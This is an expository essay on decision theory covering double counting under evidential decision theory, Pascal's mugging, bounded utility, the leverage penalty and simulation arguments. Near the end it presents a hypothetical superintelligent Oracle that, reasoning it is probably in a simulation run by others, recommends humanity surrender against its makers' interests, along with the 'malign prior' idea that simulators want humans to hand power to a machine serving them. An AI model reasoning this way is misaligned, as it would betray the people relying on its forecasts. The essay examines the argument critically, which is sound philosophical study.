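Sunday's plan also gives $33.33. A thirder who follows CDT accounts for the extra waking in her credence, while a halfer who follows EDT accounts for it in her payoff. Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that neither is open to a Dutch book in problems of this kind if Beauty has the same information at every waking. A halfer who follows CDT ignores the extra waking, so she falls for Hitchcock's Dutch book. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the credence of one half against that Dutch book by arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for the problem.

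The price of $20 comes from counting the extra waking twice, once in the credence and once in the payoff. Schwarz (2008) shows in *The Absentminded Driver* how this double counting can spoil a sensible plan. A driver wants to take the second exit off a highway, which leads home and is worth 4 to her. The first exit leads to a disastrous area worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel worth 1. She can't tell the exits apart, but she can toss a biased coin at each one and drive on if it lands tails. If tails has probability b, her plan has an expected value of 4b(1 − b) + b² = 4b − 3b². The best coin lands tails two thirds of the time, which gives an expected value of 4/3.

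Once she reaches an exit, a driver who combines EDT with a thirder's credences gets a different formula, 2(4b − 3b²)/(1 + b). Home and the motel both lie beyond the first exit, so she counts them twice, and she divides by 1 + b, the average number of exits she reaches. The formula has its maximum, 1.67, for a coin that lands tails about 53% of the time, but that coin gives her only about 1.28 on average. She has learned nothing unexpected since setting out, yet she now wants to abandon the better plan. Schwarz shows that a driver with a halfer's credences gets exactly the original formula.

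### A 99% reliable calculator

Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, found the same double counting as in Sleeping Beauty in an ordinary bet about arithmetic, without drugs or memory loss. In *EDT with updating double counts*, he imagines an agent that wants to know whether 139926 is a quadratic residue modulo 314159, which means that some perfect square leaves a remainder of 139926 when divided by 314159. The agent's prior credence in this statement, X, is one half. Its calculator gives the right answer 99% of the time and the wrong answer, at random, 1% of the time. The calculator displays "true", and someone then offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false.

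An agent betting alone should refuse. Its credence in X is now 0.99, so the bet has an expected value of 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01. It should risk at most $99 to win $1.

Christiano shows that an agent following EDT may accept the bet under four assumptions. First, the agent has impartial values and cares about the total that all its copies win. Second, the universe is large enough to contain many copies facing exactly the same decision. Christiano finds this plausible for several reasons, including interpretations of quantum mechanics in which every outcome of a measurement occurs. Third, the agent treats logical uncertainty the same way as uncertainty about the physical world. Fourth, it updates on what it has seen before it calculates the expected utility of each act.

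Let N be the number of copies that have asked their calculators about X. If X is true, 0.99N of them see "true", and if they all accept the bet, they win $0.99N between them. If X is false, only 0.01N of them see "true", but they lose $1,000 each, or $10N in total. Using its updated credences, the agent values accepting at

0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N = 0.88N dollars.

Refusing is worth nothing, so it accepts. Before it looked at the calculator, the agent would have valued the policy of accepting on "true" at

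0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 10N = −4.505N dollars,

and would have refused.

With 10,000 copies, accepting means that either 9,900 copies win $1 each, for a total gain of $9,900, or 100 copies lose $1,000 each, for a total loss of $100,000. Before anyone uses a calculator, the two outcomes are equally likely. If the agent accepts the same bet on many such statements, and about half of them are true, it will lose a great deal of money. This answers the objection that X has only one truth value, so nobody will ever experience the average.

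### When the number of copies belongs in the odds

Let c be the agent's credence after updating. Let n₁ be the number of correlated copies that bet if the statement is true, and n₀ the number that bet if it is false. For an agent that risks L dollars to win W dollars and cares about the total, these numbers replace v₁ and v₀, the values of a dollar, in the earlier formula for betting odds:

L / W = c / (1 − c) × n₁ / n₀.

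These naive odds equal the correct posterior odds multiplied by the number of correlated bettors if the statement is true and divided by the number if it is false. In the calculator bet, the correct odds are 99 to 1. There are 0.99N correlated bettors if X is true and 0.01N if it is false, a ratio that is also 99 to 1. The agent therefore breaks even at 99 × 99 = 9,801 to 1, as if it were 99.99% sure of X.

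Multiplying the odds by the relative number of copies is correct when the agent's credence doesn't already reflect that number. In the opening example, an agent was 90% sure of a statement, and twice as many copies faced the bet if it was true. The 90% came from the agent's own thinking about the statement, so it was right to double its odds of 9 to 1 and bet at 18 to 1. In the calculator bet, the proportion of copies that see "true" is what raised the agent's credence from 0.5 to 0.99, so multiplying by that proportion again uses the same evidence twice. The agent in the opening example would make this mistake if it treated the offer of a bet as evidence that the statement was true, which would raise its odds to 18 to 1, and then doubled them again to bet at 36 to 1.

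To avoid the mistake, the agent has to give up one of the two steps. Christiano thinks it can't stop counting copies without giving up EDT, because an agent that cares about everyone like it must care more about possibilities that contain more of them. He gives up updating instead. The usual arguments for updating either count the observers who would have seen a given thing or rely on Dutch books. In his view, both kinds of argument show how an agent should bet, but not which credences it should use in EDT. The agent should keep its prior credence of one half in the calculation, which gives odds of 99 to 1. It then chooses updatelessly, at least with respect to what it observes.

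A follower of CDT does not have this problem, because it counts only its own bet and refuses it at an expected value of −$9.01. But it still has to update. If it kept a credence of one half and counted only its own bet, it would ignore the calculator and accept nothing worse than even odds. A commenter on Christiano's post asks whether the argument is specific to EDT, since a theory based on logical rather than causal effects would also count the copies. The reply is that the argument applies to every non-causal decision theory that updates.

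### A defense of taking the bet

One commenter on *EDT with updating double counts* thinks the agent should accept the bet, because the copies that bet along with it are a further effect of its choice and it is right to count them. The commenter supports this by changing the case so that all N copies bet if the agent does, each on the answer its own calculator displays. At Christiano's stakes, 99% of them then win $1 and 1% lose $1,000, whether or not X is true. The total is −$9.01N, so the agent should refuse. In the original case, the copies that see "false" don't bet. If X is true, these are the copies that would have lost, so nobody loses, which the commenter regards as a real improvement in the bet.

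Nobody loses if X is true, but if X is false, the copies that stay out are the 99% that would have won. By the agent's prior credences, an average of N/2 copies bet in the original case and lose an average of $4.505N in total, or $9.01 per bet. The loss per bet is exactly the same when every copy bets, so leaving out the copies that see "false" only halves the average number of bets.

Another commenter thinks the mistake is to ignore the copies that saw the opposite answer. The agent began with a credence of one half in X, so a copy that sees "false" has as much reason to bet against X as the agent has to bet on it. If the agent bets on X, it should expect that copy to bet against X on the same terms. With these copies included, the total is −$9.01N whether X is true or false, and the agent's break-even odds return to 99 to 1.

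This reply works only if the copies that saw "false" also get an offer. Suppose that only one group can bet in each round, and chance decides whether it is the copies that saw "true" or those that saw "false". The agent then has no simultaneous bets on the other side to include, so the double counting returns. One commenter suggests that a reinforcement learner, a program that repeats whatever has earned it reward, would learn to double count here. Many identical copies of the program would have to learn at once, each rewarded according to their total winnings. If the betting group's calculators are right, 99% of the copies learn from a modest gain, and if they are wrong, 1% learn from a loss about ten times as large. On balance, this encourages the copies to bet, even though betting loses money overall.

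### Beauty in colored rooms

The table of Beauty's prices suggests another solution, which is to combine EDT with a halfer's credences. Under the standard halfer rule, the agent excludes only the possibilities in which nobody has its observations. If there are many copies, some calculators will display "true" whether or not X is true, so the agent excludes nothing. Its credence in X stays at one half, and it refuses the bet.

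Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, shows that this solution fails when Beauty's wakings are similar but not identical. Researchers wake Beauty on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she doesn't remember Monday. A fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the other of those two colours. On Sunday, a bookie sells her a ticket that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her a ticket that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey.

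| Monday, Tuesday | Sunday ticket | Tickets in white or black rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White, black | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black, white | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black, grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

If Beauty buys every ticket, she always loses 2. The Sunday ticket is worth buying on its own, with an expected gain of 1, so whether she takes the sure loss depends on whether she buys the others.

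Suppose she wakes in a white room. She can rule out black followed by grey, and she gives each of the other three sequences a credence of 1/3. Halfers and thirders agree about this, because each of the three contains exactly one waking in a white room. Two of them also contain a waking in a black room. White and black play the same role in the experiment, so under EDT she treats buying a ticket now as evidence that she also buys one in the black room. She values buying at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts. By the same reasoning, she accepts in a black room. Under CDT she counts only the ticket in front of her, which is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, so she refuses.

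On Sunday, the plan of always buying these tickets would have been worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3 to her. The plan looks better from inside the white room because she has excluded the only sequence in which buying a ticket in a black room loses money, but still counts the money she would make in black rooms in the other sequences.

Beauty could escape the Dutch book by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see someone treat a person on their left kindly, we also expect them to be kind to people on their right, unless we know of a relevant difference between the two sides. We can also suppose that a brain examination has shown Beauty that the color of a room doesn't influence her decisions. The Dutch book still works if she is only 99% confident that she would do the same in the other room. The bookie has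 no unfair advantage either, because he could go through the experiment with her, forgetting Monday as she does, and still know which ticket to offer.

Conitzer concludes that EDT is at fault, at least where a choice is evidence about similar choices. He leaves open whether a restricted version could be kept for cases where a choice is evidence about something else, such as a predictor's forecast. Christiano instead blames the updating. A Beauty who followed EDT and kept her Sunday credences would value the tickets at −3 and refuse them. The Dutch book shows that a person who both updates and follows EDT can lose money for certain, but it doesn't show which of the two she should give up. Christiano's solution has the advantage of keeping the argument for cooperating with one's copies, though it requires an agent to ignore, for some purposes, evidence it plainly has.

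### Copies created after a win

Another example in the comments on Christiano's post concerns a thirder's credences. These follow the self-indication assumption, which favors possibilities that contain more observers in one's own situation. Suppose an agent cares only about how much money a particular charity receives. It can donate $10 now or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. It can also cheaply create up to 1,000 copies of itself in any state of mind it chooses.

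The agent considers a policy that the commenter calls "buy and copy". Under this policy, it buys the ticket and does nothing more if it loses. If it wins, it donates the $100 and then creates 1,000 copies of itself that remember nothing after the present moment and believe they are still deciding whether to adopt the policy.

Suppose the agent adopts the policy. If the ticket wins, 1,001 observers will at some time have been in the agent's present state of mind, and if it loses, there will be only one. Weighting each result by its number of observers, the agent calculates that its probability of having won is

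(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01 / 11 = 0.91.

The agent therefore expects the charity to receive $91 under the policy, compared with $10 if it donates now. But creating copies doesn't affect the lottery, so the ticket's expected value to the charity is still only $1. Although the agent is 91% sure that it has done well, it has given up $10 for an expected $1.

The commenter considers this a nearly decisive argument against combining EDT with the self-indication assumption, though some adjustment might help. The agent in this example makes its own copies, so the example, unlike the calculator bet, does not require a large universe that already contains them. The commenter now believes that a similar scheme works against agents with halfer-style credences, and credits Vivek Hebbar with producing it by combining the lottery and a Dutch book.

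### From calculators to proofs

A calculator can be wrong, so its display is ordinary evidence. The same commenter once thought that an agent could refuse to update on observations and still update on what it has proved, but later found a counterexample, which was simplified in April 2026.

Let Y1 and Y2 be two independent mathematical statements, each with a prior credence of one half, and let X be the statement "Y1 and Y2", which has a prior credence of one quarter. Half of the agent's copies try to prove Y1 and the other half Y2. Anyone who tries to prove a true statement succeeds, and nobody has time to try both. The agent proves Y1, so its credence in X rises to one half, and the fair odds on X are 1 to 1.

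Under EDT, the agent also considers the other copies. If X is true, both groups have found proofs, and everyone bets and wins. If X is false, Y2 must be false, so only the copies that proved Y1 are betting. Twice as many copies bet if X is true, so the agent breaks even at 2 to 1. The table shows the results of betting at those odds for one copy from each group.

| What is true | Who bets on X | Result of risking $2 to win $1 |
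|---|---|---|
| Y1 and Y2 | Both | +$2 |
| Only Y1 | The copy that proved Y1 | −$2 |
| Only Y2 | The copy that proved Y2 | −$2 |
| Neither | Nobody | $0 |

The four rows are equally likely under the prior credences, so the pair loses an average of 50 cents. At odds of 1 to 1, each loss would be $1 and the pair would break even on average. The agent has again used one fact twice, because its proof of Y1 raised its credence in X, and the larger number of copies with proofs then raised its odds.

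In May 2026 the commenter added a Dutch book. Before the agent tries to prove its statement, a bookie offers it a bet in which the agent pays $1 if X is true and receives $1.10 if its own statement is true but X is false. Each result has a probability of one quarter, so the agent accepts. If the agent finds a proof, the bookie offers a second bet, in which the agent receives 70 cents if X is true and pays $1.20 if X is false. This is a bad bet at a credence of one half, but the agent thinks twice as many copies will bet if X is true, so it values the bet at 0.5 × 2 × $0.70 − 0.5 × $1.20 = $0.10 and accepts. Over the two bets, it loses 30 cents if X is true and 10 cents if only its own statement is true.

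The agent breaks even if its own statement is false, so this is not quite a guaranteed loss. The bookie could make it one by charging one cent for the opening offer, which the agent would pay because it values the offer at 2.5 cents.

This is very close to a version of the colored rooms that Conitzer describes, in which nobody loses any memory. Two Beauties share a bank account. One wakes only if there is a white room, and the other only if there is a black one. Waking in a white room corresponds to proving Y1, and waking in a black room to proving Y2. The only difference is that both Beauties wake with probability one half, while both statements are true with probability one quarter. Conitzer is less sure that a joint loss of this kind shows irrationality. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, rational players can both end up worse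 off than if they had cooperated. But the two Beauties, unlike those players, want the same thing.

The commenter who devised the Y1 and Y2 example still thinks the case against updating on proofs is weaker than the case against updating on observations. One reason is that "buy and copy" does not seem to have a version for logical updates. The other is that situations like that example are rare, whereas unreliable evidence about mathematics, such as a calculator's display, is common.

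This example also depends more on who belongs to the correlated group. In the calculator bet, the agent needs to be correlated only with copies that saw the same display, whereas here it must be correlated with copies that proved a different statement. If the agent thinks its choice is evidence only about other copies that proved Y1, it will expect the same number of them to bet whether or not Y2 is true, and it will bet at the fair odds of 1 to 1.

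The distortion is also more limited with proofs than with calculators. If proofs are never wrong, no copy has a proof of a false statement. For a bet on Y1 itself, n₀ is then zero, and counting the proof twice makes an agent no more certain than counting it once. Double counting distorts the odds only when the agent bets on another statement, such as X, that its proof makes more likely.

Another commenter doubts that the difference between logic and observation matters. The agent makes the same mistake at the same odds if we replace Y1 and Y2 with claims about how fast the universe is expanding and how much ordinary matter it contains, and replace the proofs with conclusive experiments. This seems right for this example. The main remaining reason to treat logical and empirical updating differently is then the "buy and copy" lottery, and the commenter who proposed it says only that they don't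 see a logical version of it.

Another participant in the discussion asks whether an agent that accepts this reasoning could keep learning mathematics, or would have to freeze its credences in mathematical statements too. An agent that froze them would have to bet as though Y1 still had a 50% chance of being false, even after seeing the proof of Y1.

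## Why very large stakes strain expected utility

The agents in the last section lost money because they counted their correlated copies twice. If the stakes are large enough, an agent with no copies can also go wrong by maximizing expected utility.

### The St. Petersburg game

A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and keeps doubling from there. The game ends on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and then pays $2ⁿ, so each possible ending adds $1 to the expected payment. There are infinitely many possible endings, so the expected payment is infinite.

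An agent that maximizes expected money should therefore pay any finite price to play. If it pays $1,000, it profits only if the first nine tosses all land tails, which happens about once in 512 games.

A real casino would run out of money. If it can pay at most $2³⁰, or about $1.07 billion, the game's expected value is only $31, because the first 30 possible outcomes add $1 each and all the longer games together add another $1. This limit is a good reason not to pay $1,000 to play at a casino, but the problem remains for an agent that thinks there is some chance, however small, of being able to keep doubling what it values.

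In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of money grows with its logarithm, an idea that also underlies Kelly betting. Each doubling of the prize then adds the same amount of utility, and for a player who starts with nothing, the game is worth as much as a guaranteed $4. But the casino can make the expected utility infinite again by squaring the prize each time, paying $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on. If utility has no upper limit, some prize is always large enough to make up for the falling probability.

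### Pascal's mugging

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* works through a case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that involves only one finite prize. A mugger asks an agent how likely he is to keep any promise he makes, and the agent answers one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). The mugger then asks for $20 now and promises 100 quadrillion dollars tomorrow. If dollars stand for units of utility, the promise has an expected value of $100 and the deal is worth a net $80, so the agent hands over the $20. The mugger can repeat the offer until the agent has nothing left.

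An agent that sets its credence after hearing the mugger's promise is still vulnerable if that credence falls too slowly as the promise grows. If the agent halves its credence each time the promise becomes ten times as large, each increase multiplies the offer's expected value by five, so the mugger can keep raising the promise until the agent accepts. If the credence falls in exact proportion to the promise, the expected value stays the same. For example, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of $10 quadrillion and a one-in-100-quadrillion chance of $1,000 quadrillion are both worth $10, so an agent that refuses to pay $20 for one will also refuse to pay $20 for the other.

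A credence that falls faster than the promised reward grows would also stop the mugger. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues for exact proportion, because otherwise the mugger could ask for a penny 2,000 times, with a small promise each time, and get $20 from an agent that would have refused a single large deal. This argument seems weak, because the same mugger makes all 2,000 promises and the agent can judge them together.

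It is harder to explain why an agent's credence should fall as fast as the promised payoff grows. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions. In Donald Knuth's notation, 3↑↑3 means 3 to the power of 27, which is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. A standard way of assigning prior credences gives simpler hypotheses more credence, halving it for each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest description. "He will save 3↑↑↑3 people" is barely longer than "he will save a thousand people", so its credence is only modestly lower, while its payoff is larger by a factor too large to write out in full.

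The St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging strain expected utility for the same reason. An expected value adds up payoffs, each multiplied by its credence, and the laws of probability don't require credences to shrink faster than payoffs grow.

The requirement that credences add up to 1 doesn't force an agent to give a low credence to any particular population. It does rule out giving every possible population N a credence of at least 1/N, because the total would be infinite. But an agent could give credence 1/2 to a population of 10, 1/4 to a population of 10¹⁰, 1/8 to 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, and so on. These credences add up to 1, and the expected population is still infinite.

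### Christiano's impossibility result

The trouble might lie only in multiplying and adding, in which case an agent with unbounded utilities could compare its options in some other way. Christiano has a result that makes this unlikely. It concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and it assumes that the agent can compare any two lotteries, including ones with infinitely many prizes. It then makes three assumptions about the agent's preferences:

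- The agent never prefers one lottery to another while also preferring the second to the first, so it never prefers a lottery to itself.
- There is an endless series of outcomes, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that the agent prefers A₁ to some ordinary outcome A₀, and would always exchange any outcome in the series for a coin toss between the next one and A₀.
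- If the agent exchanges every prize in a lottery for something it prefers, it prefers the new lottery to the old one. This is called dominance.

The outcomes could be worth 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, but the proof doesn't use these numbers. In one version, the agent has a lottery whose probabilities are in the second column of this table. It exchanges A₀ for A₁ and every other prize for a coin toss between the next prize and A₀.

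| Outcome | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| A₀ | 1/3 | half of the 2/3 that was on all the other prizes = 1/3 |
| A₁ | 1/3 | all of the 1/3 that was on A₀ = 1/3 |
| A₂ | 1/6 | half of the 1/3 that was on A₁ = 1/6 |
| A₃ | 1/12 | half of the 1/6 that was on A₂ = 1/12 |

The pattern continues for the rest of the series. The agent prefers every new prize to the one it gave up, so by dominance it prefers the new lottery to the old one. But the two lotteries are identical, so the agent prefers a lottery to itself, which contradicts the first assumption.

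Christiano concludes that an agent with unbounded utilities will probably have to stop basing its decisions on probabilities, because no adjustment to the expected utility formula avoids the contradiction.

One critic accepts all three assumptions about preferences but doubts that an agent must have preferences about lotteries with infinitely many prizes. Perhaps, as n increases, the probability that someone can really play the St. Petersburg game for n rounds falls much faster than the description of that hypothesis grows. Christiano agrees that the requirement to have such preferences is open to doubt, but thinks his own beliefs already form such a lottery. A universe with 3↑↑↑3 people seems to him only about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than ours. He has never heard anyone argue that we should be perfectly confident the universe isn't huge, though he has heard people argue that we should be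 confident it is.

Christiano also thinks the contradiction would matter even if these lotteries could never occur. Suppose someone's intuitions favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, and they learn that B is impossible. They no longer face an inconsistent choice, but they have still learned that their intuitions were unreliable.

The critic also objects to treating whole universes as outcomes. Probabilities and utilities work well for questions such as whether the shop has milk, but it may be a mistake to extend them to questions about which mathematical laws govern everything. This objection seems harder to answer, because it explains why the method works in ordinary life. But in making it, the critic accepts much of Christiano's conclusion, since the objection provides no way to choose when the largest possible stakes depend on what kind of universe we live in.

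### Putting a limit on value

A ceiling on utility rules out the endless series of outcomes that the proof requires. It also gives the agent a reason to refuse the mugger. If nothing can be worth more than 20 billion to the agent, a promise of 100 quadrillion with a one in a quadrillion chance of being kept is worth at most 0.00002. The agent will pay $20 only if its credence that the mugger will keep the promise is above one in a billion.

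*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an immortal agent would have no reason to do anything more once it reached the ceiling on its utility, and might stop moving and starve. A utility that approaches the ceiling without ever reaching it avoids this problem, because the agent always has more to gain. But a ceiling that is too high still leaves the agent open to mugging, and with one that is too low, an agent whose mission is to reduce human suffering might lose interest while the population, and its suffering, continued to grow.

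The ceiling also makes the agent cautious when its utility is already close to the maximum. Suppose that n happy lives have a utility of n/(n + 10 billion), which can never exceed 1. A world with a trillion people then has a utility of 0.9901. If the agent accepts a 1% risk of losing everything, its expected utility is at most 0.99, so it will refuse that risk no matter how many lives it could add. Christiano is drawn to the intuition that one should accept a 1% risk to double the size of the world, but he thinks it has to be given up.

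Christiano thinks a universe with 10³⁰ people might matter twice as much as one with 10²⁰, or hardly any more, but not ten billion times as much. He therefore cares less about each life in a larger universe. His critic finds this counterintuitive because it makes the importance of helping someone depend on how many people live in distant galaxies.

One defense of a ceiling is that the number of different people who could be created is limited. A human brain has a finite number of possible states, far fewer than 3↑↑↑3, so most of the people in the mugger's promise would be exact duplicates of others. If duplicates add no value, the promise has limited value. However, a pig on a factory farm doesn't suffer any less just because millions of other pigs are having almost the same experience.

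People's intuitions about large numbers do not settle whether value grows in proportion to population. Suppose we can either keep a civilization of 10¹⁰⁰ happy people or accept a gamble with a 90% chance of losing it and a 10% chance of having 10¹⁰² happy people instead. The gamble has ten times the expected population. Some people are sure that they should refuse it, and take this as evidence that value does not grow in proportion to numbers. Others would tentatively accept it, and suspect that anyone who refuses is comparing the exponents, 100 and 102, instead of the populations.

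### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another reply is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his word then adds nothing to the expected utility of paying him, whatever he promises.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* shows how to exploit someone who treats any probability of 1/20 or less as zero. You roll a twenty-sided die with them. If it lands on 1 to 19, you pay them a penny, and if it lands on 20, they pay you everything they own. They treat a 20 as impossible, so they expect only to gain, and they keep playing. After 20 rolls, there is a 64% chance that they have lost everything. The same bet works against someone with a lower threshold if the die has more sides.

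The rule also depends on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. Each face of the die has a probability of 1/20, so the rule treats every face as impossible, although one of them must come up. If the agent considers only "20" and "not 20", the rule treats only "20" as impossible. Any sufficiently detailed description of tomorrow has a probability below one in a quadrillion, so an agent that ignored all such descriptions would ignore every way tomorrow could go.

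Repeated risks cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below one in a million, and each trip by a shortcut to work carries a one in two million risk of death. If it takes the shortcut every day for 50 years, it accepts a total risk of about 0.9%. It could avoid this by applying the threshold to its policy for the whole 50 years. But then its decision about one trip depends on how many others it counts as part of the same policy, much as correlated choices depend on who belongs to the group.

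### The leverage penalty

According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested why the agent's credence should fall in proportion to the size of the promise. Suppose the fate of 20 quadrillion people depends on one person's choice. Very few people can be in that person's position, so the agent should start with a credence of only about one in 20 quadrillion that it is the one choosing. This reduction is called the leverage penalty.

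Let c be the agent's credence that there is a world in which one person can help N others. The expected number of people the agent can help is then

c × (1/N) × N = c.

N cancels out, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more. The penalty lowers only the credence that the agent's choice determines what happens to N people. The agent can still believe that N people exist, whereas a rule that assigns tiny credence to huge populations would prevent this.

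An agent that applied no penalty but cared 1/N as much about each person would get the same product. As with betting odds, an observer could not tell from the agent's choices whether the factor of 1/N came from its beliefs or its values. Critics of the penalty think the difference matters because credences are supposed to describe the world. They argue that an agent whose values lead to absurd choices should change its values, not its credences.

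*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the penalty makes us too pessimistic about ordinary problems. If global warming will affect trillions of people, we should apparently start out giving ourselves less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing anything about it. But forty independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if we can affect the climate as if we can't, are enough to overcome a prior of this size.

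No realistic evidence can overcome a prior of one in 3↑↑↑3. Suppose the mugger opens a hole in the sky to prove his powers. If there is even a one in 10²⁰ chance that an illness or a trick would make the agent see this, the sight can multiply the odds in the mugger's favor by at most 10²⁰, which makes almost no difference to a prior that small. The agent will keep refusing to pay the $20 whatever the mugger shows it, and if he is telling the truth, 3↑↑↑3 people will die as a result.

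It is also unclear whose credences the penalty applies to. A bystander who overhears the mugger has no power over the 3↑↑↑3 people. If the bystander can believe the mugger while the agent can't, they disagree despite having the same evidence. A natural reply is that standing next to such an important person is almost as rare as being one, so the bystander should be equally skeptical. A mugger could also promise N years of happiness to the agent alone, which a penalty based on the number of people wouldn't cover. The penalty can be extended by counting moments instead of people, because almost all the moments in such a long life would come after the choice.

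Correlated decisions are harder to deal with. Suppose N people each make an ordinary choice, such as what to have for lunch, for the same reasons. None of them is in an unusual position, but under EDT each one's choice has stakes proportional to N, and the penalty doesn't prevent this.

Christiano also doubts that the penalty fits how we learn about our influence. Many people already believe that our choices could affect 10⁵⁰ future lives. His critic advises us not to worry about 3↑↑↑3 people until we have the same kind of reasons to think we can affect them. Christiano replies that we can already say a lot about which actions would make enormous amounts of value more likely, even without knowing how the universe came to be so large.

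### Huge payoffs that depend on mathematics

The leverage penalty relies on the agent's uncertainty about its own position, but the truth of a mathematical statement is the same from every position. Suppose an agent has checked a proof of a theorem and has credence one in a quadrillion that the theorem is false. It can pay $20 to run a machine that will create N happy people if the theorem is false. Should the penalty stop it from paying?

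The following answer is not from the literature. The agent needs to believe both that the machine works as described and that the theorem is false. The penalty applies only to the claim about the machine, because few people ever control anything so powerful, while the same mathematics holds for everyone in the crowd of N people. If the agent already has conclusive evidence about the machine, the penalty no longer affects the decision, and a large enough N makes the $20 worth paying.

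One could try to apply the penalty to the theorem anyway. If the theorem is false and the agent runs the machine, there will be N + 1 people, only one of whom made the choice. If it is true, there will be only the agent. An agent that regards itself as a random member of whichever population exists should therefore divide its odds on the theorem being false by N + 1.

Under this penalty, the agent's credence in the theorem would, strangely, depend on whether it planned to run the machine, since without the machine there is no crowd. A mathematician who had the same proof but no machine would disagree with the agent about the theorem. The penalty could even override a calculation. Suppose the machine instead pays off if a distant digit of pi is 7, and a computer that is wrong once in a billion times gives 7 as the answer. If N is a trillion, the agent should still be more than 99% sure that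 the digit is not 7 and that the computer has made a mistake.

It seems better to apply the penalty only to the agent's position, but the penalty then gives no protection once the agent knows that a huge payoff depends on a mathematical statement. A ceiling on value or a probability threshold would still stop the agent from paying, but with the drawbacks described above. A more direct remedy would be to leave out the case in which the theorem is false, because that case was never possible.

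### Simulations of important decisions

Under the leverage penalty, an agent that seems to hold enormous power should doubt that the power is real. Matolcsi suggests that the agent should also doubt that it is where it seems to be. He makes this argument briefly in *Probabilities are not the right concept* and more fully in an earlier post, *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*.

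We seem to be living in the period that decides whether our species spreads through space or dies out. Such a period occurs at most once for each species and uses a tiny share of the energy that a mature civilization could control. That civilization might want to simulate minds in this situation. Suppose, for illustration, that it controls 10³⁰ times as much energy as the original minds used, and has a one in a billion chance of spending a billionth of that energy on simulating them. The simulations would then get, on average, a trillion times as much energy as the originals.

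Simulating one mind and what it observes takes much less computation than simulating a planet, so many of the simulations may be short and contain only one person making one interesting decision. An agent making an important decision should therefore give substantial credence to being in one of them. This affects even its credence that it will rain when it steps outside, because a short simulation may not include anything outside. The more important the decision seems, the more the agent's estimates depend on guesses about who would simulate it and why.

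Matolcsi illustrates the danger with an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts what it will observe. Humanity asks it whether the President will be happier in ten years if humanity fights an alien neighbor or if it accepts the neighbor's unjust demands. By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war. But the Oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation run by a civilization that wants to influence Oracles in the real world, and that most such civilizations have values closer to the aliens' than to ours. They would reward a recommendation to surrender by showing the Oracle a satisfied President. The Oracle therefore predicts that the President will be happier if humanity surrenders, and in the real world humanity gives up its territory.

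According to Matolcsi, the humans asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. The decision matters far more in the real world, where large parts of the universe depend on it, than in a small simulation that may end within the hour. He applies the same reasoning to himself. While writing about simulations, he thinks he is probably in a short one that contains only him, though his credence in this falls below one half when he is at the beach. While writing, he also thinks he has a decent chance of seeing a message of thanks in the sky before the simulation ends. Yet he would not bet $100 on seeing it, because money is worthless to someone who is about to stop existing. In the formula for betting odds, v₁ is close to zero, as it was for the forged banknotes, so he bets almost as if he were certain to be in the real world.

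This advice depends on altruism, as the Evidentialist's Wager did. Someone who cares only about their own future has no reason to give more weight to the real world, and Matolcsi says he has no good answer for them.

Katja Grace, in *Are we so good to simulate*, questions whether simulated people who wrongly believe they are in the real world would outnumber the people who really are. A commenter imagines that each real civilization simulates 100,000 others, of which only 100 are deceived. Most civilizations would then know they are simulated, but most of those that think they are real would be wrong. Grace replies that this example assumes a hundred deceived civilizations for every real one, which is what she questions. Schwarz considers the argument that rationality requires us to give negligible credence to any scenario in which our experiences are radically deceptive. He thinks this argument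 is hasty, because David Chalmers has argued that ordinary beliefs about tables and trees could still be true in a simulation.

Other critics accept that there may be many simulations but deny that the Oracle could learn anything from this. They argue that if every possible goal is equally likely among the simulators, their influence cancels out. Matolcsi replies in the comments on his post that all simulators would share at least one goal, which is for us to hand power to a machine that works out what the simulators want and does it. One objector still doubts that any amount of computing could reveal how the simulators' values are distributed. Another commenter says that the Oracle is defective because its makers wanted predictions about the real world, and that a better design would ignore its performance in simulations.

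One commenter initially rejected the whole argument as too informal, because it is easy to make mistakes when estimating how simple a hypothesis is. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, the same person later gave some credence, with many reservations, to Christiano's related argument about Solomonoff induction. This is a formal method that weights hypotheses by the length of the programs that generate them. It does not account for the fact that its user must be part of the universe, which may leave it open to manipulation.

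Using expected values may not remove the instability either. To calculate them, an agent needs credences about which worlds exist, and those credences were the source of the instability. Matolcsi answers that expected values are harder to manipulate, because a tiny simulation of the agent has little effect on them. If the simulators offer something of real value, responding is a fair trade. This answer works only if the agent can say how much the real world matters relative to the simulations.

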